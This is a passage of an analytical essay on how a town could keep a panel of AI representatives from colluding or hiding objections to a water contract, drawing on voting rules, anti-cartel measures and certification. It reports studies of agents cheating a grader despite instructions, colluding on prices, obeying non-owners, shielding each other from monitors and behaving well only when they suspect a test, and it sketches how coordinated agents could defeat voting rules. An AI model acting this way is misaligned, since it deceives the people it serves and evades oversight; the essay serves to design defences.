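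Everyone predicts that between 60 and 90 percent of members will vote for the plan, because nobody is sure whether it is good. In a large group, the actual vote will be close to 90 percent if the plan is good and 60 percent if it is bad. A vote below the prediction therefore suggests that the plan is bad, even though most members voted for it. With seven votes to four, the odds are about 5 to 1 that this plan is bad.

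Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the price of artworks, Prelec and colleagues found that the rule made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48 percent fewer errors on state capitals but only 14 percent fewer on general knowledge, where most people predicted nearly even votes, which left little room for a minority answer to be more popular than predicted.

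The rule is less reliable in a group as small as eleven. If nine of the eleven accept in the example, the vote is 81.8 percent, just below the average prediction of 82.4 percent, so the rule rejects a plan that is 88 percent likely to be good. The table shows how often each method would decide correctly under the same assumptions.

| Number of representatives | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular rule |
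|---|---|---|
| 11 | 81% | 77% |
| 101 | 76% | 99% |

In simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, Prelec and colleagues found that the rule also did well in small samples, though not perfectly. The town might still do better to treat a surprising result as a reason to reread the contract than as a verdict. The rule also makes sense only for questions with a best answer. If seven residents care more about low bills than about new pipes, their preference doesn't become a mistake just because somebody expected eight or nine residents to share it.

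Language models seem to be less suitable voters. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) finds that, under its assumptions, the rule does worse on average than a majority vote when combining models' answers, while an inverted version of the rule does better. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) used only three models and averaged their predictions instead of comparing votes with predictions, as is usual. It describes those results as exploratory.

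### How coordinated answers defeat the rule

An agent that wants the contract signed can vote to accept and predict that hardly anyone else will. In the example with seven votes to four, three of the seven doing this would be enough to change the result. If they predict 0 percent and the others answer honestly, the average prediction drops from 80 to 57 percent. Acceptance then becomes the surprisingly popular answer because it has 64 percent of the vote.

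Using the median prediction would stop these three, but not six or more who coordinated. Prelec and colleagues suggest the Bayesian truth serum, which scores people for predicting others' answers accurately and for giving answers that turn out more popular than predicted. Someone who cares about the score and expects the others to be honest then does best by answering honestly. Representatives that care only about getting the contract signed would accept a bad score.

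If all eleven representatives collude, they need little planning to defeat the rule, because a unanimous vote always equals or exceeds the predicted vote, which can't be higher than 100 percent. The same is true if all eleven honestly misread the cost clause. The rule can amplify a minority's knowledge only if some representatives vote differently from the rest.

### When dissent does harm

*Conflict in intensive care units*, a review of disagreement in hospitals, reports that meta-analyses find only a weak overall link between disagreement about a task and team performance. The benefits appear mainly when the disagreement stays separate from personal conflict, and when researchers measure the quality of a particular decision rather than the team's general output. The vote on the water contract meets at least the second condition, since it is a particular decision.

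A mistaken dissenter can also do damage. Burton (1987), in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, found that even slight negativity could significantly influence the final vote in nominal groups. A procedure that lists every objection will include bad ones, so a careless remark about the operator could lead the group to reject a contract the residents need.

Rowe and Wright recommend ending a Delphi exercise when answers become stable, usually after three rounds, even if they still differ. In one study they cite, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell. Rowe and Wright consider it a mistake to hold more rounds to force agreement when members have good reasons for different estimates.

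A group can also finish without choosing a single answer. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) addresses debates that end in unanimous errors. It uses a statistical method that keeps a set of answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. With a target of 95 percent, the sets contained the right answer in 93 to 97 percent of cases across eight subjects. Setting the size of these sets requires many similar questions with known answers, which the town does not have. But its representatives could still report that two options remain open and leave the choice to the residents.

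Dissent for show is the hardest drawback to detect. If the town rewards objections, its representatives will produce them, and agents with a shared objective can do so without harming that objective. One might publish a minority statement objecting to summer roadworks on the high street while all eleven say nothing about the cost clause. The vote would be ten to one, the residents would see what looked like a healthy debate, and the contract would pass. Choosing statements for how much they invite disagreement does not prevent this, as Habermolt's attempt showed.

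Residents can test an objection by asking whether it names a clause they can read and whether accepting it would change the decision. The complaint about roadworks fails the second test because the operator could satisfy it by promising to dig in the autumn, without changing any other term. Applying both tests will identify trivial objections, but it won't uncover serious ones that nobody raised.

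## Separate loyalties, outside checks and protection for agents that report

A representative that is trying to get the contract signed will not raise the objection that would stop it, however well the town organises the discussion. The town therefore also needs to know whom each representative serves and who would find out if it served someone else.

### Who appoints, instructs, pays and inspects

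Suppose the water operator offers the residents eleven free representatives. It could secure a unanimous vote for the plan through its choice of agents, without bribing or instructing any of them. If 30 percent of the agents on the market overlook clauses that pass on costs, eleven picked at random would include six or more such agents only about 8 percent of the time. But if the operator first tested a hundred agents on sample contracts, it could pick eleven that all overlook these clauses. Each would judge the plan honestly and still vote for it.

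| Question | Arrangement that threatens dissent | Better arrangement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The operator supplies all eleven | Each resident chooses her own | Most residents choose the same popular agent |
| Who instructs it? | The supplier's hidden instructions override the resident's | The resident can read every standing instruction | Training may have given it aims that no instruction mentions |
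| Who pays for it? | The operator pays a fee per signed contract | The residents pay a fee that doesn't depend on the vote | The supplier also does business with the operator |
| Who can inspect it? | Only the supplier sees its messages | The resident and an outside auditor see them | Messages may not reveal why it voted as it did |

An agent may obey people other than its owner. Shapira reports in *Agents of Chaos* that agents in a two-week live test complied with people who didn't own them. A representative that exchanges messages with the operator might also comply with the operator's requests, even if someone else owns it.

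Separate loyalties remove a motive for hiding an objection, but they do nothing about the errors that copies of one model share.

### Agent advocates and the duty of loyalty

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes platform agents, which belong to companies and act in those companies' interests, from agent advocates, which users control and which act only for them. The paper is mostly about shopping, search and social media, but its way of classifying intermediaries also suits the town. It classifies them by whether they represent one side, as a lawyer should, or go between several, as a matchmaker does, by whose interests they advance, and by how far they determine what the parties can do at all. By this standard, a single system that served all eleven residents and the operator would be a go-between, even if it gave each of them a separate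 chat window.

An advocate could run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. Kapoor and colleagues want it to use openly available models, because a company that supplies a closed model can change its strategy later. They also want public computing power, rules that stop platforms from blocking users' agents, and a right for users to take their data elsewhere. Without that right, a resident would find it hard to replace an agent that has learned her wishes over several years, so its supplier would have less to lose by serving her badly.

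The legal model is the fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, whose duty of loyalty requires putting the client's interests first. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) also argues for a personal agent that acts as its user's fiduciary. It warns that making a model more capable does not make it more benevolent, since a more capable model trained to retain customers is just more effective at retaining them.

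A duty of loyalty would give a resident someone to sue, but it wouldn't by itself change how a model behaves. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials showing which model and tools an agent uses, who is accountable for it, and possibly whether it meets a fiduciary standard. They admit that nobody has come close to ensuring an agent's loyalty, and that companies selling advocates would face the same temptations as platforms.

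They also accept that advocates don't address collusion or correlated failures. To address these, they suggest clearinghouses, which are independent servers that would handle agents' transactions, monitor them for collusion and offer redress. The town would have to trust the clearinghouse as well.

### Advisers with opposed mandates

The town could hire two advisers, one to argue for the contract and one to argue against it. In theory, advisers with opposite aims bring out more of the facts than advisers who agree. Besides separate instructions, the adviser arguing against the contract needs to see the whole contract, the right to question the operator, and a supplier with no stake in the deal.

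How the opponent is paid matters too. If the town pays both advisers only when it signs a contract, both gain from signing, even though one is supposed to argue against it. Paying the opponent for every rejection rewards it for exaggerating flaws, and a flat fee gives it no reason to look hard for them. The best compromise is probably to pay it for each flaw that an engineer confirms, whatever the outcome of the vote.

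The town can also test the opponent with ten old contracts, five of which contain a costly clause the town already knows about. An opponent isn't much use if it secretly wants contracts signed and so misses most of the five, or if it objects to everything and so flags all ten.

Opposed mandates can also keep a third option from being raised. One adviser argues for signing the contract and the other for rejecting it, so neither has a reason to mention that the town could renegotiate the cost clause. To bring out such options, the town could require each adviser to name the single change to the contract that would best answer the other's case.

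Current agents may not be well suited to such roles. Anthropic says that agents still have trouble treating one another as distinct peers with their own goals. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) describes a test in which groups of Claude agents with conflicting goals attacked one another in a shared workspace. The town's two advisers should therefore work on separate systems and exchange only documents.

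### Measures borrowed from the fight against cartels

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the ways people fight collusion into five kinds and proposes a counterpart for AI agents for each. The paper is mainly conceptual, so most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The last column applies the measures to the town.

| Measure | Human example | What the town would need |
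|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion for a cartel | A penalty that changes an agent's behaviour, and proof of which agent is responsible |
| Leniency for those who report | MAN revealed the truck cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | A reward, and someone able to check reports |
| Monitoring and audit | Electricity regulators screen bids for suspicious patterns | Full logs, and a record of how honest representatives vote |
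| Changes to the population | A fourth mobile operator in France broke up coordination among the other three | Different models, and regular newcomers |
| Governance | Bidders certify that they have not consulted their competitors | An overseer that the agents' suppliers do not control |

The evidence on sanctions is mixed. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation of simple learning programs that set prices, in which collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty for pricing above the market average grew. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a market in which language-model agents decide how much to produce, with 90 runs per condition. Severe collusion occurred in 50.0 percent of runs without rules and 44.4 percent with written principles alone, a difference that could easily be chance. It occurred in 5.6 percent of runs with public rules backed by warnings, fines and suspensions.

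*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports a much weaker effect. In its pricing game, another copy of the model acted as a "warden" that could fine the sellers. On a scale where 0 is full competition and 1 is monopoly, the sellers' profits fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, a change well within the margin of error. The two studies differ in the game, the models and the way fines worked, so it's hard to say which difference mattered. Perhaps agents adapt more easily to fixed public rules than to fines that another model imposes at its discretion.

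In *Institutional AI*, 81 of the 90 runs with enforcement had at least one sanction, but the first took effect in about the fifth round on average. A group that votes only once would have signed the contract by then. A supplier could also replace a suspended agent with a nearly identical version that has a clean record, so the town should penalise suppliers as well as agents.

The hard part of monitoring is telling whether agents are coordinating or just behaving alike because they had the same training. This requires a baseline, which a town that has never used representatives doesn't have. Announcing the monitoring may achieve little. When the pricing agents learned that their behaviour would be monitored, their score fell from 0.44 to 0.28, but the runs varied so much that the fall may not be real. When they learned that their thoughts would be monitored, it stayed at 0.44. An AI monitor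 may also protect the agents it watches, according to research covered in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), though critics attribute that result to the experiment's design.

Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits, so that agents can't predict when they will be checked and behave well only then. This works better against repeated misconduct than against a single omission. If the water contract has 40 clauses and an auditor compares a random ten with the summaries, she has a 25 percent chance of noticing that the cost clause is missing from them. For a single important contract, she should check every clause that affects the price.

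A 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues, which Idowu and colleagues cite, gives some support for changing the population of agents. It found less collusion among language-model agents when there were more of them and their algorithms were more varied. In Cahyono's checking game, newcomers did not pick up the habit of colluding once the reward had stopped, but newcomers won't help if every model on the market has the same aim. Replacing a representative could also lose what it knows about its resident, though the town could keep that knowledge on file and delete only the agent's memory of its dealings with the other agents.

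Governance mostly means keeping those who run the agents apart from those who check them. For instance, a supplier should not decide what counts as collusion by its own agents. The town could also start with minor decisions and keep a way to suspend all eleven representatives at once. Suppliers might have to declare that their agents did not coordinate with the others. This wouldn't prevent collusion, but a false declaration is easier to punish than a secret agreement. The case for these rules rests largely on experience with people. The rules can also interfere with one another. For example, limiting what agents may say to each other can silence an agent that would have reported the others.

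### What a report has to be worth

Leniency programmes set off a race to confess, because the first member of a cartel to report gets the best treatment. Suppose eleven representatives gain 33 points by pushing the contract through and divide them equally. One that reports the scheme gives up its 3 points and receives a reward R. If nobody else will report and there is no other penalty, reporting pays only if

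R > G / n

where G is the total gain and n the number of members. Large cartels are therefore cheaper to break. With 33 members, a reward of just over 1 point would be enough.

Fines and future contracts change the price:

| Situation | Value of silence to one representative | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|
| One contract, no chance of discovery | 3 | More than 3 |
| One contract, one-in-five chance of a fine of 10 | 3 − 2 = 1 | More than 1 |
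| Endless contracts, each weighted at 0.8 of the one before | 15 | More than 15 |
| Another member is about to report, and the fine is 10 | −10 | None, since immunity is enough |

A high reward also tempts honest agents to make false accusations. Suppose the town's auditor wrongly confirms one false report in ten, and an agent loses 2 points when the auditor rejects its report. A false report then earns 0.1R − 0.9 × 2 on average, which is positive if R is above 18. For the endless contracts, a reward between 15 and 18 would attract true reports but not false ones. If the auditor wrongly confirmed one false report in five, the upper limit would drop to 8, below the 15 needed to attract true reports, so no reward would work. Improving the auditor may therefore help the town more than raising the reward.

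Idowu and colleagues point out that agents could also take turns colluding and reporting one another to collect rewards. The town can make this unprofitable for the group by taking back the gains from collusion and paying the reward out of the other members' fines.

Other agents may also retaliate against a reporter by excluding it from later deals. For pricing programs, Banerjee proposed in 2023 to guarantee the revenue of the first seller that cuts its price if the others punish it by cutting theirs. In theory, nobody has to pay this guarantee, because its existence is enough to make the sellers compete. In the town, the equivalent would be a promise that a representative keeps its seat and speaking time after a report, together with a channel that the others can't read.

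All of this can fail if the representatives value the signed contract itself. Representatives have to divide points among themselves, but every agent that wants the signature gets its full value. If each values it at 33, the reward for reporting has to exceed 33 whatever the size of the group, so a smaller reward is no longer enough to break up a larger group. Even an agent that wants only the signature and that no reward would tempt might report a trivial breach by another representative to gain the residents' trust before the vote.

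It's also unclear what counts as a reward for a language model already in use. A developer can make reporting more common by rewarding it during training, but promising points after training helps only if the model happens to respond to such promises. An agent that colludes without representing its actions as collusion also can't knowingly report them as such.

### What 100 research agents did

In a case study that Google DeepMind researchers published in September 2026, some agents exposed cheating without being asked. The details here come from press accounts of the paper. According to the technology site tbreak, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues gave 100 agents 71 mathematical statements to prove. The agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had the same main instructions but different personas. The instructions included a warning that the system would detect cheating and give no credit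 for it. The agents could write on a public board, message one another and read a library of every proof the grader accepted.

In the first hour, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one of them found a flaw in the grader, and others learned the trick from the library. Within 27 minutes the grader had accepted fake proofs for the remaining 34.

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
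| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused, and in many cases protested |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed the flaw |

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* and Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) give the same percentages, which amount to 24 whistleblowers and 14 cheaters. Nearly two thirds of the agents that noticed the flaw therefore refused to use it. Fewer than 24 may have reported anyone, though. Infobae says the agents in this group declined to cheat and "en algunos casos" (in some cases) tried to denounce the others, while tbreak credits the whole group with organising resistance.

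The whistleblowers lost even though they outnumbered the cheaters. They warned their peers, filed complaints and staged boycotts, but they could not punish anyone or remove fake proofs from the library, and nobody read the complaints until the run was over. Each problem also went permanently to the first agent with an accepted proof, so honest agents had fewer problems left to work on as the run continued. One agent that switched to cheating decided that the threat in its instructions was a bluff after it saw others cheat and go unpunished.

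It is encouraging for the town that copies of one model disagreed about whether to go along with the cheating. Differences in their personas, or in what each agent happened to read, were enough to divide them, and tbreak reports that the division recurred in independent runs. But these agents had an explicit rule against cheating and could check a suspicious proof. The cheats were also taking problems that the honest agents wanted to solve, and some protesters asked the organisers to reopen the pool, so reporting served their own interests too. One whistleblower guessed that the organisers had planted the problems to test for cheating, and an agent that suspects a test may behave better than usual. The Next Web calls the guess correct, though it also reports that the researchers had not set out to test whether agents would cheat.

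Paglieri and colleagues conclude that agents need institutions, such as sanctions that start mild and become harsher, and rules that the agents help to make. The Indian Express quotes their warning that agents without legitimate channels will set up hidden ones, so people should provide channels that humans can monitor. The agents in the study had no power to sanction, so the study does not show how they would have used it. In a group with a shared objective, the majority could use that power to punish the one agent that reports. The town might therefore let any representative postpone the vote until a resident has read its report, but allow only humans to impose sanctions.

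### Certifying agents in advance

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that agents pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions. It argues that neither a firm's instructions nor an agent's written reasoning reliably reveals collusion, so agents have to be judged by results. The test should stay off the public internet and change often. Each agent should face varied counterparts, including copies of itself, known colluders and known competitors. The certificate would cover one fixed set of instructions, and any later change to them or to the model would void it.

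An agent would also have to set sensible prices. When the researchers told the DeepSeek model to avoid collusion, its profits fell but its average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90, further above the competitive price of $1.47, so both sellers and customers were worse off. A test for the town's representatives should likewise include good contracts, because otherwise an agent could pass by rejecting everything.

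Some early evidence suggests that agents could pass certification. The researchers lowered the average price to $1.49 by adjusting the model's internal activations. The reverse adjustment produced the strongest collusion in the study, so certification would offer little assurance if somebody could undo the change afterwards.

Several parts of the proposal fit representatives poorly. Nobody can calculate the right vote on a water contract the way economists can calculate the competitive price in the game. Fixed instructions are awkward too, because each representative holds a different resident's wishes in memory and updates them after each conversation. An agent that passes alone may also fail in a group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that a group does not necessarily have the safety properties of its members, so the town would have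 to test all eleven representatives together.

An agent might also recognise the test and behave well until it ends, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. The certification paper suggests checking the model's activations for signs that it takes the situation for a test. A hidden cost clause in a twenty-year contract is neither visible nor reversible, so monitoring agents in use and punishing violations would not be a reasonable alternative for such violations, though critics may prefer it and call all this premature.

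### Checks by the residents

The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how AI could represent people, says a representative needs a way to decide when to act and when to ask its principal. It also wants developers to test continuously how faithfully an agent represents someone and to search actively for gaps. Its own tests compare models' predictions with the survey answers of demographic groups. An agent could do well on these tests and still misrepresent a resident who disagrees with most of her demographic group.

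The simplest check is for residents to read what their representatives said in their name. People rarely do this, as Habermolt's few revisions suggest, but even rare checks can reveal a fault that all the representatives share. If each of eleven residents has a 10 percent chance of checking, there is a 69 percent chance that at least one will, and she can warn the others. A fault in only one representative has a 10 percent chance of being found. In either case, the resident has to compare the transcript with the contract, because a clause that nobody mentioned won't appear in the transcript.

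Residents who find a problem need time to act on it, so the town should wait a few weeks between the representatives' vote and the signature. But withdrawing one vote from a unanimous eleven doesn't change the outcome, so it would be better if two or three withdrawals triggered a vote by the residents themselves. If one withdrawal were enough, one stubborn resident could hold up every decision.

A vote by the people is the most reliable of these checks, because the representatives then cannot commit anyone to the contract. Eleven residents can easily hold a vote, but turnout in a city would be low, which is why representatives were attractive to begin with. It makes sense to reserve votes for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as the water contract, and leave the dates of roadworks to the representatives. The residents should write down their own views before they see the tally, which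 might sway them. They also need at least one account of the contract that doesn't come from the representatives, or they may approve it based on a summary that leaves out the cost clause.
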